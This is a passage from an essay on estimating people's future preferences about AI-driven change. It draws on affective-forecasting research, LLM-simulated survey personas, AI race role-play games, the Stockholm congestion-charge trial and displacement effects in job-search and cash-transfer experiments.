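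*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009) reprints the study's abstract, which gives sample sizes of 25 and 88, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers say another person's report should be more accurate than imagination when people differ little from one another and imagination is badly wrong, and less accurate when the opposite is true. They did not claim to know which situation is more common in everyday life.

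Asking someone who has already had the experience is well suited to a five-minute date, because another student had met the same man under the same conditions and the date did not change either woman's tastes. Nobody has yet lived in a transformed economy. The closest witnesses are people who have lived through part of the change, such as a translator whose clients now use software, but almost everyone around them still had a job. Their reactions probably vary far more than reactions to a speed date, because losing a job is different for someone with savings who hated the work than for someone without savings who liked it. And if the experience has changed what they care about, as Paul argues some experiences do, they are judging the new life by their new values.

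Gilbert faced a version of this problem when Time's reporter asked him about choosing a spouse. He conceded that the only useful informant would be someone who had already been married to that person, but added that even their account might not help, because he was a different man with his second wife than with his first. He then laughed and said he was almost certainly falling for the biases he studied.

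Witnesses also misremember. Transplant patients later recalled their lives before the operation as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the improvement look bigger. Researchers would do better to ask early adopters how life is before anything changes, then ask the same people the same question afterward.

### A living room from the future

Designers sometimes build part of an imagined world and let people walk into it, a practice known as design fiction. In *Experiencing the Future Mundane*, Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues (2024) fitted out a small caravan as a living room where AI appeared to choose and adapt what was on television. There was no profiling. Researchers outside the caravan watched through a camera and chose the responses, and they never told the visitors. Visitors sat on a sofa while a voice reminiscent of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*,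 said it was collecting data about them. A robotic arm with a camera came out of a cupboard and seemed to scan their faces. In one exchange the voice announced a medium to high risk of heart disease and recommended a walk. During the drama that followed, a fan blew on the audience whenever the wind blew on screen, and at the end a printer produced a receipt listing the data that had supposedly shaped the story.

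The team interviewed 50 visitors in Salford and Bath in 2023, for about fifteen minutes each. Many had enjoyed the experience. They also assumed that companies already track nearly everything they do, and accepted this as a condition of taking part in modern life. But the vast majority did not want the system at home. They found it unnerving that the AI controlled the experience while assuring them that they did, and they doubted that whoever sold the system would act in their interests. They asked for a kill switch, data sharing that was off by default, and an AI that would advise them but leave the choice to them. One visitor objected that a drama tailored to each viewer would spoil the pleasure of talking about it with somebody else.

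The BBC had earlier commissioned workshops in which 150 people discussed scenarios about generative AI in the media. Crabtree and colleagues think the caravan drew out richer answers than the workshops did. That is plausible, since people find more to say about a camera that has just pointed at them than about a written description of one. However, nobody tested both methods on comparable groups.

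The team states clearly that the expectations it uncovered are those of the present. It deliberately provoked them by displaying machinery that a commercial product would hide, with signs announcing the AI and captions showing when it was gathering data. Some of the unease may therefore have been a reaction to the display. A family that owned such a television might stop noticing the camera within a fortnight, or might resent it more each month, as people do with noise. Visitors who said they wouldn't want it at home were making an affective forecast after one short visit. Their objections are still a good guide to what a longer trial should measure, and a trial designer worried only about privacy could easily have missed their point about shared viewing.

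### Role-playing the arrival of advanced AI

Role-play exercises cover the whole transition but leave out domestic life, which the caravan showed on a small scale. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as the leaders of the United States, China and large technology firms, all racing to build transformative AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) presented an early version as a way to explore plausible futures, find the critical decisions and promote shared visions of beneficial AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

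Some stories recurred. Teams stole one another's models. Firms stressed safety when talking to governments and often neglected it internally. Blocs formed along national lines, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good endings nearly always required rivals to cooperate. Players' beliefs also shifted, sometimes a lot. They tended to start out worried about privacy and biased algorithms and end up worried about catastrophe. This is based on the impressions of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper.

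What players learned depended partly on the designers' assumptions. The designers set the pace of AI progress faster than their own median forecasts because they wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than they expected. Real progress then turned out closer to the game's timetable than to the designers' forecasts, which counts in the game's favor as a warning. But players who came away expecting rapid change had not discovered it by playing, because the designers had written it into the rules.

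Players' existing views also affected how they played. They resisted a scenario in which one company grew rich enough to control the future, which the facilitators thought might reflect good judgment about markets or a failure of imagination. American players who had been portraying a president of one party found it hard to switch to a president of the other. Someone who struggles with that is unlikely to play a citizen of a transformed economy convincingly. The roles are also limited to presidents and executives, with none for ordinary workers such as bus drivers. A game of this kind can help officials see how a world might come about and which agreements they would regret not having made, but players learn very little about whether they would like living in it.

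### Populations of simulated people

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to answer surveys in place of people. For *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and had a model answer questions as each of them would. A policymaker could in principle put a proposal to such a simulated population overnight.

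The researchers checked these agents against the people they imitated. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the usual score divides the model's accuracy by how well a person reproduces her own answers when asked again, in this case two weeks later. On a long-running American survey of social attitudes, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports scores of 0.83 for agents based on the interview and 0.86 for those that also had survey answers. Agents given only demographic details scored 0.74. In economic games, where people make choices about money, the score was 0.66. A separate project built "digital twins" of 2,058 Americans and scored 0.88; the twins matched about 72 per cent of the answers exactly. Michael Bernstein, one of Park's co-authors, told Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview comes nowhere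 near capturing a whole person but does seem to give a sense of their attitudes.

A more demanding test of a simulation is whether it can predict what people will say later. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, using a panel of Dutch households that answers questionnaires year after year. They built each persona from one panel member's answers from before 2023, then compared its predictions with the same person's answers from 2023 onwards. They used 500 respondents for each of two tasks and tried models from three companies.

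On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 48 per cent of answers when it had no information about the respondent, and 53 per cent when it had a full profile and the most relevant past answers. The personas were better at reproducing the overall spread of opinion, especially on family, politics and religion, where people's answers tend to be stable. They did worst on personality and on social life and leisure, which depend more on lived experience and on how people see themselves. They were also least accurate where people disagreed most or gave unusual answers. A council that wanted to know what residents would do with their free time, or whether they would feel lonely on an empty bus, would be using the method where it is weakest.

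Simulated people also tend to be too sensible. On one question in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) about how to handle information, 99.8 per cent of the twins gave the textbook answer, against 71.5 per cent of the humans. Simulated experiments have a related fault. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison with 156 published studies, in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But where the human studies had found no significant effect, some models produced one up to 83 per cent of the time. A government testing a policy on simulated people could easily see a reaction that real people would not have.

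Some scholars have suggested using simulations where human data cannot exist, including for future attitudes. Hullman and colleagues argue that a simulation that closely matches human answers in one setting may still be systematically wrong in another. They prefer to combine the model's answers with a sample of real ones and correct statistically for the difference. Researchers can do this for a survey of today's voters by asking some of them, but they can't yet do it for a simulation of life in a transformed economy because nobody has lived in one.

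This limitation would remain even if the models became much more accurate. A simulation of a bus driver draws on what the real driver told an interviewer, what other people have written, and what its builders tell the model to assume. If the simulation is good, then when asked whether she would enjoy a life without paid work, it should give the answer the real driver would give a pollster today. That answer is itself a forecast, with the usual errors. The builders could tell the model that she has had ten years to get used to not working, but they would then have to specify how those years change a person or leave that to the model, and the answer would depend on that assumption.

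A defender of simulation could reply that models are trained on many accounts by people who retired, lost their jobs or won the lottery, and may have learned how such events change what people want. Researchers could test this with panels like the Dutch one, by building personas of people a few years before retirement and checking whether they predict what the same people say several years into it. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that simulation can capture how retirement changes people, since millions have been through it and written about it while most adults around them went on working, but much weaker evidence that it can capture how people would change in a world where most adults had stopped working.

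## Whether the preference people hold after a trial should count

Some people change their minds about a new arrangement when a trial lets them experience it, rather than imagine it or ask others about it. This can happen because they have got used to the arrangement or have stopped hoping for anything else, so their new opinion is not necessarily better informed. Whoever ran the trial will still be tempted to treat it as the informed one, since these people have lived with both arrangements. In Stockholm, where researchers surveyed residents before, during and after a road toll trial, a majority against the toll turned into a majority for it.

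### A toll forced on an unwilling city

Transport economists had wanted for years to charge drivers for entering central Stockholm at busy times, but had little support from the public or politicians. Before the 2002 election Annika Billström, the leader of the Stockholm Social Democrats, promised that there would be no road tolls in the next term. Her party won, but nationally it needed the Greens to govern, and in return they demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, describes the row that followed, in which 39 per cent of newspaper articles on the subject were negative and 3 per cent positive. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, quote the head of the charging office, who later said that local Social Democrats had seen the scheme as "the most expensive way ever devised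 to commit political suicide". Opponents, confident of winning, called for a referendum, and the politicians agreed to hold one after the trial.

Stockholm began charging drivers on 3 January 2006. Owners paid €1 to €2 each time their car crossed the inner-city boundary on a weekday, in either direction, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the boundary was 28 per cent lower that month than a year earlier, and from March the reduction settled at a little over a fifth. Congestion fell by 30 to 50 per cent. The trial ended on 31 July, and driving into the centre was free again. In a referendum that September, 53 per cent of valid votes in the city were for keeping the charge. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, which had no legal force. Including them gives a majority against the charge, but the only municipalities that held votes were ones where polls already showed a majority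 against it. The centre-right parties that took power in that month's election had opposed the charge, but they honoured the city's result and reintroduced the charge in August 2007.

Few trials meet so many of the six conditions. The charge covered the whole area that a permanent one would cover, its main effect appeared within days, the authorities switched it off, and the vote came before any permanent commitment. The remaining condition is about authority, meaning whether the opinion people held at the end of the trial should have settled the matter.

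### Support among people who saw no benefit

Six surveys between 2004 and 2011 asked residents how they would vote on the charge. Among those with an opinion, support fell from 43 per cent in 2004 to 34 per cent in 2005, just before the trial. It rose to 53 per cent in April 2006, after four months of charging, then to 65 per cent in December 2007 and 68 per cent in 2011. Some surveys covered the whole county and others only the city, but Eliasson compared matching areas and found that the difference in coverage had little effect on the results.

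More people came to support the charge, but probably not just because they saw the queues shrink and concluded that it worked. In 2005, 19 per cent of survey respondents expected the charge to reduce congestion a lot. In 2006 and 2007, 31 per cent thought it had done so. By 2010 the figure had fallen to 15 per cent, lower than before the charge began, yet support was about twice as high. Support also rose among both believers and doubters. It went from a low of 63 per cent to 90 among people who thought the charge brought large benefits, from 35 per cent to a peak of 77 among those who saw some benefit, and more than tripled among those who thought the charge did nothing.

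Dividing people by how often they paid, or expected to pay, gives the same picture. The figures are Eliasson's, in per cent, again without the undecided:

| Would vote yes | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No car in the household | 68 | 62 | 77 | 83 |
| Has a car, never pays | 47 | 32 | 53 | 69 |
| Pays sometimes | 29 | 24 | 44 | 63 |
| Pays often | 21 | 15 | 30 | 53 |

The bottom row is the most surprising. Between 2005 and 2011, support among the drivers who paid most rose from 15 to 53 per cent, but the share of them who believed in large benefits rose only from 14 to 15 per cent.

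Many people also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29 per cent of respondents were yes-voters who said they had become more positive that year. When a survey in 2007 asked about the same period, only 13 per cent said so. More people than that must have switched sides, because the yes vote had grown by 19 percentage points. Drivers also underestimated how much their behaviour had changed. Their answers implied that they had cut their trips across the boundary by 5 to 10 per cent, but private car trips had fallen by about 30 per cent.

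### Learning, relief, resignation and politics

A driver who couldn't tell whether congestion had changed might still learn from the trial that paying €4 a day, or taking the train, was less trouble than she had feared. Before the trial, people expected packed trains, jams on the ring roads and technical breakdowns, but these mostly didn't happen. Eliasson accepts that this kind of relief won some people over but doubts that it could produce such a large and lasting rise in support in every group. Relief may explain more of the rise in the first few months than Eliasson allows, because people without cars had also heard that the trains would be packed.

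Other evidence suggests that people were responding to what the charge did. Hårsman and Quigley, as reported by Börjesson and colleagues, found that support in the referendum was stronger in voting districts where residents saved more time or paid less, though party loyalty also mattered. Traffic data offer similar evidence. After the charge ended in July 2006, traffic rose again but stayed 5 to 10 per cent below its 2005 level for the next year, although roadworks and faulty counters make the exact figure uncertain. Some drivers may have tried the train because of the charge and found that they preferred it. Others may have bought a motorcycle and kept riding it to avoid wasting the purchase.

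Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, could swing opinion even if nobody learned anything from the trial. Suppose the charge costs a commuter €4 a day and saves her ten minutes. Before it starts, she sees the money as a loss and the ten minutes as a gain, so she votes no. Once she is used to the faster journey, abolishing the charge would mean losing the ten minutes and gaining the money, so she votes yes. This explanation fits the referendum less well, because by September nobody had paid for several weeks and most of the time saving had disappeared. It still fits if voters continued to treat conditions in the spring as normal.

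People may also come to accept whatever they think is inevitable. In an experiment by Schade and Baum, participants were more positive about road charges when the researchers had led them to believe that the charges were certain to be introduced. This could explain opinion in Stockholm after 2007, when the charge was permanent and no party proposed abolishing it. It explains opinion during the trial less well, since residents knew that the charge would end in July and that they could vote to reject it permanently.

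Eliasson favours an explanation from social psychology. Few people have a settled view on road pricing, so they borrow one from a similar subject they already feel strongly about. They dislike the charge if they see it as a tax and like it if they see it as an environmental measure. During the fight over the broken promise, both sides argued in moral terms, and some of the talk was hostile to cars in general. Support fell by 15 percentage points among car owners who would never pay, but by only 6 among those who would pay often. Later the referendum gave the charge legitimacy, the centre-right parties adopted it, and the government earmarked the revenue for a new bypass, which signalled to motorists that driving was acceptable after all. The debate then shifted from morality to price levels.

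The timing supports him for the later years. The yes vote in September 2006 matched the April survey, so support seems not to have changed over the summer. It then rose by 12 points before December 2007, and for about a year of that time nobody paid the charge. Four months of renewed charging may explain some of the increase, but the political settlement probably explains more of it.

Experience of the charge clearly played some part in the rise in support during the trial. Hamilton and Eliasson surveyed Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon and found similar residents with similar concerns in all three. Stockholm differed only in having lived with a charge, and the other two cities held roughly the views that it had held before 2006. The size of the effect depends on the starting year. Support grew by 19 points during the trial if measured from 2005, but by 10 if measured from 2004, because the political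 row had pushed it down in between. Opinion before the trial was therefore no more stable than opinion after it, since it had moved nine points in a year when nobody had paid the charge or saved any travel time.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Stockholm's trial had no randomly chosen comparison city without the congestion charge, so nobody can fully separate the effect of experiencing the charge from the effect of the politics. A trial in which people gave up something they already had did include a comparison group. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Compared with people who kept their accounts, they spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They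 also knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. After the four weeks, they used Facebook much less than before and valued it less.

Economists often estimate what a free service is worth by asking people how much money they would accept to give it up. The experiment suggests that these estimates can be too high, because they come from people who have not recently tried going without the service. Projection bias would produce this error if someone who checks Facebook every hour assumes that a month without it would feel like the first hour.

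Since a lottery decided who left, the time away must have caused the lower valuation, but it could have done so in several ways. People might have discovered that they didn't miss the service. They might have lost a habit, and so stopped wanting something they would still have enjoyed. Or they might have grown attached to their new routine, as they would have to any other. The rise in well-being favours discovery, because it is separate evidence that the time away did them good, though it may be weak evidence. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports two later experiments, run before the 2020 election. Compared with one week away, six weeks away improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 of a standard deviation for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook gain would move a person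 from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fox in *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) to illustrate what he called adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Elster was criticizing the form of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, if the fox thinks the grapes are sour, keeping him away from them does him no harm. But he thinks so only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping him away.

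Adaptive preferences could also make people's wants useless as a guide to policy. Elster points out that if people came to like whatever they were given, every policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose between them. A government could then introduce any technology it wanted, wait, and report that the public was content.

Adjusting one's desires is not always a mistake. A Buddhist may train herself to want less because she has thought about it and believes she will live better. The fox's desires change without his noticing, and he ends up with a false belief about grapes. Elster thinks this difference matters. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* attributes to him the charge that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, and names Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen as critics of such preferences on other grounds. Breakey adds that few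 writers would ignore these preferences altogether. It seems right not to ignore them after a trial either, because a resident who has resigned herself to driverless buses would still find it disruptive if the council took them away.

Like the fox who could not reach the grapes, frequent drivers in Stockholm could not get rid of the charge during the trial. But they knew the trial would end and that they could vote on the charge in September. The bowel-surgery study suggests that people adapt less to what they can still undo. If so, an opinion formed during a trial with a fixed end should reflect less resignation than one formed after a launch.

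### The reversal test on a toll

People can also be biased towards whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. Their evidence includes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with very reliable power and the other with frequent cuts and lower bills. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable power, 60 per cent preferred the service they had, as did 58 per cent of those with frequent cuts. In each group, 6 per cent preferred the other group's service.

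Bostrom and Ord test for the bias by asking someone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction whether it would also be bad to change it in the other. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present value cannot be improved on. If she has no good explanation, there is reason to suspect that she favours that value merely because it is the present one. Few possible values of a quantity are better than all those near them, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Their example is a safe way of raising human intelligence. Many people who think this would have bad results also think it would be bad to lower intelligence, which commits them to the view that human intelligence is already about as high as it should be.

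In Stockholm, the quantity is the price of driving into the centre at 8:30 a.m. In 2005 the price was zero, and two-thirds of residents with an opinion were against raising it. Presumably hardly anyone wanted to lower it either, which would have meant paying people to drive in at rush hour. Opponents of the charge therefore had to explain why zero was the right price. They had respectable answers. Bostrom and Ord accept that a change can be too expensive to make or too risky, and a toll requires cameras, invoices and extra room on the trains.

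In 2009, two years after the charge became permanent, a poll asked residents whether it should go up, go down or stay the same. Börjesson and colleagues report that 18 per cent wanted it higher, 26 per cent lower and 56 per cent unchanged. This majority's preference was harder to justify under the test, because changing the price is easy once the cameras are running and nobody had shown that the existing price was the best one. Eliasson (2014) explains in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that the city had set the price to reduce traffic by 10 to 15 per cent, a target loosely based on earlier proposals, and that traffic had fallen by about a fifth. Residents may have been reluctant to reopen a quarrel that had filled the newspapers for four years, which would be a reasonable ground for leaving the charge alone.

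The two results resemble the electricity survey. Most residents seem to have thought zero was the right price when the price was zero, and €1 to €2 the right price when it was €1 to €2. But the survey compared two groups of Californians at one time, while the Stockholm results come from one city before and after a trial from which people could learn. The reversal test gives reason to suspect both majorities, but it doesn't show which was wrong. People usually apply the test to those who resist a change, but a successful trial makes the change the status quo, and status quo bias then favours keeping it.

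A second version of the test is designed to make the bias cancel out. In Bostrom and Ord's story, a poison in the water supply is about to dull everyone's mind, and a gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. People should surely take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to the water to prevent that, so people would be accepting an increase in intelligence that they would have refused if offered it at the outset.

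The same argument is less conclusive for a toll. Suppose a bridge closes, sending a fifth more traffic into the centre, and the city introduces a toll that exactly offsets the increase. Someone who would keep the toll after the bridge reopens has a reason to want it even where no bridge ever closed. But someone could consistently prefer to drop it and let the queues return to their old length, because drivers go on paying a toll every day, whereas the therapy in the story has no further cost.

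Stockholm switched off the charge before the vote, which partly did what the poison does in the thought experiment. "Leaving things as they are" could mean returning to the charge that had applied in the spring or keeping the roads free, as they were that week. A voter biased towards the status quo could have voted either way, so the bias was less likely to decide the result than if the charge had still been in force.

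Some philosophers think the test proves less than it seems to. Clarke (2016) argues that it needs modifying, that the people it targets have a reply its inventors overlooked, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they believed. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, denies that the bias is always irrational. On one view he discusses, it is reasonable to favour valuable things that already exist over equally good or better replacements. A resident who has known the driver of the number 7 for years may want to keep him for that reason, without thinking that a town with no drivers should hire some. The same reasoning would favour keeping a late-night driverless service once people had built friendships and jobs around it, so it supports the old arrangement before the trial and the new one afterwards.

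Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test can show less when the proposed change is larger, because it is no great coincidence if the best value lies somewhere within a wide range. The test also needs a quantity that people can raise or lower, such as a toll. An economy in which most people no longer work differs from the present one in many ways at once, and it isn't clear what the opposite change would be.

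### Telling learning from adjustment

Whether people have learned a preference or merely adjusted to an arrangement depends on how they would have felt had the arrangement been worse. A passenger has learned to like driverless buses if she would have liked them less had they been late, frightening or dirty, but has merely adjusted if six months would have got her used to almost anything. Most real changes of mind involve some of both. Forgetting that one used to think differently is not evidence of either. Stockholm's drivers, for example, overlooked most of the trips they had given up, even though giving them up was a sensible response to the congestion charge.

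By this standard, the pattern across Stockholm's voting districts counts as a sign of learning, while the tripled support among people who thought the charge did nothing is a sign of adjustment or politics. The quality of this evidence depends on the trial's design, and a council could get a clearer answer by planning for the question in advance.

A council could put driverless buses on half its routes for six months while the other half kept their drivers, then swap. If passengers at the end mostly preferred whichever kind they had ridden last, they had adjusted to it. If both groups preferred the same kind, they had probably learned something about it. The council could also check whether approval rose as fast on routes where the driverless buses kept breaking down as on routes where they ran smoothly. If it did, the quality of the buses had little effect on approval. To measure resignation,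 the council could choose routes by lot, commit to keeping the new buses on some for five years and to withdrawing them from the others in June, and tell passengers which applied to their route. Any extra approval on the five-year routes would be a rough measure of how far people were accepting the buses because they couldn't avoid them.

Stockholm's idea of stopping the trial before asking people for their verdict is also worth copying, preferably with a longer pause. That gives people time to return to their old habits, and the council can watch what they do as well as listen to what they say. The council should also record what people think at each stage, because the surveys of 2006 and 2007 show how unreliable their later accounts of those opinions would be.

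These designs would miss a change in values that both groups share. Suppose half the participants spend a year without work and then a year with it, and the other half do the reverse. If both halves end up preferring life without work, the order made no difference and the result looks like learning. But the idle year may have made all of them less ambitious and fonder of company, and they may be judging work by those new values. They would be like the friends in Paul's story who have become vampires and recommend it. Pettigrew's advice to weigh past and future selves would still apply, but comparing groups can't determine the weights.

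Eliasson ends with the related question of whether officials who know that voters tend to accept policies after trying them may advise politicians to introduce ones that voters reject. The question troubles him because the same argument could excuse almost any paternalism. He quotes his colleague Karin Brundell-Freij, who asks how planners can avoid treating people's changeable preferences as permission to change them. The problem was less serious in Stockholm because voters had a real chance to refuse the policy, although politicians broke a promise when they imposed the trial.

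### When the product also shapes its judges

Unlike a toll camera, a conversational assistant exchanges messages with its users all day, and its maker can adjust it according to what keeps them coming back. In a trial, the product therefore directly influences the people who will judge it.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe how this already happens with recommender systems, the software that picks the next song or video. The software infers what a user likes from her clicks, then offers her more of it. Her behaviour shapes her preferences as well as reflecting them, so the loop can carry her tastes far from where they started. If behaviour changes preferences, a common defence of such systems fails. Designers often claim that the systems only influence behaviour and leave people free to choose, but the systems have also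 helped to form the preferences behind those choices.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend the point to newer systems, including chatbots that people use as therapists or romantic partners. Researchers who try to make AI do what people want usually treat people's preferences as fixed. Kanwal and Tran draw on several decades of psychology and economics to argue that people partly construct their preferences as they go along. For example, people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no firm opinion beforehand. Anyone trying a new technology is in roughly that position, as most Stockholmers were with road pricing. Kanwal and Tran want developers to regulate how a system affects its users' preferences over time. They consider influence acceptable if it leaves people with preferences that are coherent, based on sound information and still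 endorsed on reflection, and if it stays within limits that guard against manipulation.

Influence of this sort can be welcome. People take up a language or an instrument partly to become someone who loves it. Franklin and colleagues therefore use two kinds of second-order preference to distinguish permissible changes from manipulation. The first is about what a person wants to want, as when someone has racist reactions and wishes she did not. The second is about how a person's wants come about. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste by learning about it but object to acquiring it through addiction, or through a technique she never noticed.

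Before a trial starts, participants could be asked which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would not. One woman might write that she hopes to become more patient with her children and does not want to start needing an assistant's approval before she makes up her mind. A year later, someone other than the operator could ask her the same questions and compare the answers. Her first answers need not override her later ones, since she may have been wrong about what would be good for her, and if she had never used such a system, she could hardly have listed everything it might change. But they would be the only record of what she wanted before the assistant could influence her. A second group could use a version of the assistant that does not adapt to its users, which would help to show how much of any change came from the personalisation.

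## What small pilots miss about full adoption

Suppose the council takes every precaution against habit and resignation, and passengers still like the driverless buses on two of the town's twenty routes. Their approval applies to a town with only two driverless routes. The drivers from those routes have moved to the other eighteen, so nobody has lost a job. When a driverless bus breaks down, one with a driver soon comes along. The manufacturer keeps two engineers at the depot because it hopes to sell the council the rest of the fleet. Little of this would hold if every town in the country switched, so the council could be wrong to rely on the passengers' accounts even if they are accurate.

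Small pilots miss scale effects, which are consequences that appear only when many people or organisations adopt something. For example, a few hundred adopters can't move wages or prices in a large economy. The quality of a service and people's expectations of one another can also change with scale. A pilot can also miss effects that are already happening if they fall on people outside it, whom nobody is measuring.

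### A gain that disappears when everyone has it

Suppose a country has 100,000 people looking for work and 40,000 vacancies. Employers will fill all 40,000 within six months, however good the applications are, so each person has a 40 per cent chance of a job. A company launches an AI tool that spots vacancies early and writes better applications. Someone who has it is one and a half times as likely to get a job as someone who doesn't. The employment ministry gives the tool to 1,000 job seekers, chosen at random, and waits six months.

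Of the 1,000 people with the tool, 597 find work, compared with the 400 who would have done so without it. The number of jobs hasn't changed, so the other 99,000 people get 197 fewer jobs between them. Their chance of finding work falls from 40 per cent to 39.8 per cent, a change too small for an ordinary survey to detect. The ministry compares 59.7 per cent with 39.8 per cent and correctly reports that people with the tool were 50 per cent more likely to find work than people without it. It then gives the tool to everyone. All 100,000 people send better applications for the same 40,000 jobs, and each person's chance returns to 40 per cent.

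If a share *p* of job seekers has the tool, the chance of a job for someone without it is 0.4 / (1 + 0.5*p*), and for someone with it one and a half times that. In per cent:

| Share with the tool | With it, find work | Without it, find work | Gap | All job seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7 | 39.8 | 19.9 | 40 |
| 50 | 48.0 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 40 |
| 90 | 41.4 | 27.6 | 13.8 | 40 |
| 100 | 40.0 | – | – | 40 |

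The ministry could repeat its comparison at any stage of adoption and get an impressive result. When nine people in ten have the tool, they are barely better off than if nobody had invented it, and the 13.8-point gap between them and the remaining tenth is almost entirely harm to that tenth. Each person in that tenth would still be right to get the tool. If it costs €50, the country will have spent €5 million by the time everybody has it, and everybody will be back where they started.

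A pilot can choose who gets an AI tool by lottery, so that the groups with and without it are alike at the outset. But comparing them afterwards measures the tool's effect only if giving it to one person doesn't affect anyone else.

The example assumes a fixed number of jobs, which is the worst case. In the models economists traditionally use to study unemployment, firms respond to keener job seekers by opening enough new vacancies to absorb them, and nobody loses out. An ordinary pilot would show a gain both in a country like that and in the one in the table, so researchers couldn't use it to tell the two apart.

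### Job-search help in 235 French labour markets

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that could tell them apart. From 2007 the French government paid private agencies to help graduates under 30 who had been out of work for at least six months. Each graduate was supposed to meet an assigned caseworker every week, and the agency earned three-quarters of its fee only if the graduate found a lasting job and kept it.

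The researchers held two lotteries. They sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones and drew lots within each group to decide what share of the eligible graduates would be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. Then they drew lots among the graduates in each area to decide who would get the offers. Most trials hold only this second lottery. The first gave the researchers a group of graduates in areas without the programme, whom it could neither help nor harm.

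Eight months later, among graduates who had been jobless at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those in the same areas who were not. A standard evaluation would have measured only this difference. But the graduates without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than graduates in areas with no programme. Compared with graduates in those areas, the ones offered help were ahead by only 0.3 of a point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

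Fewer than half of the jobless graduates accepted the offer. Allowing for this, Crépon and colleagues calculate that for every 1,000 who took part, 36 had found a long-term job because of the programme, while 48 other graduates in the same areas had missed out on one. They warn against reading much into the net loss, since zero is well within the margin of error. Comparing people only within areas would have led them to credit the programme with 57 jobs per thousand. By twelve months the participants' lead had gone. The programme seems mostly to have helped some people find work a little sooner by making others wait.

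Reliable evidence of displacement appeared only in areas of high unemployment, among graduates who were looking for work after the 2008 recession began. So the traditional models may be about right when employers are hiring, and the table may be closer to the truth when they aren't. A ministry that piloted the scheme in a prosperous town in a good year could easily have concluded that it harmed nobody, then extended it nationwide just before a slump.

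Even this experiment was far from full adoption. Eligible graduates made up on average 19 per cent of the young people looking for work, so even where all of them were offered the treatment, about four-fifths of young jobseekers were not. That is probably why the researchers could not show that displacement grew as they treated a larger share. Eligibility rules do not limit the adoption of an AI tool that anyone can download.

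### Money that spread to the neighbours

Scale can also make a programme better than its pilot. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied grants of about $1,000 that the charity GiveDirectly gave to each of more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. (Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers, co-founded the charity.) Each grant equalled three-quarters of what such a household spent in a year. Over the peak twelve months, the grants amounted to more than 15 per cent of local economic output.

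Here too the researchers varied the share of villages treated. They grouped 653 villages by location and drew lots to decide whether a third or two-thirds of the villages in each group would take part. In the villages that took part, every household with a thatched roof got the money.

A year and a half after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 per cent more than they would have without the programme, about the same gain as recipients had at that point. Recipients had spent their money in local shops and mills, whose owners then paid out more in wages. Each dollar added an estimated $2.50 to the local economy. Prices rose by only 0.1 per cent on average, and by less than 1 per cent even when the payments were at their height. A likely reason is that local businesses had time to spare. The typical shop or workshop had one worker, who served about two customers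 an hour and could serve more without hiring anyone.

A smaller trial that gave money to scattered households and compared them with their neighbours would have understated the programme's benefits, because the neighbours gained too. In France, the same comparison overstated the benefits by counting the neighbours' losses as part of them. Comparing whole villages would have been little better, because the average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages and the money spread between them.

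Egger and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their design. The cash came from donors abroad, so nobody in the area paid tax to fund it. The sum was enormous locally but less than a tenth of one per cent of Kenya's national output. A government making such payments nationwide would have to raise the money, and shops in Nairobi might have less spare capacity. The payments were also one-off, and trials that pay people for longer raise a separate question about time.

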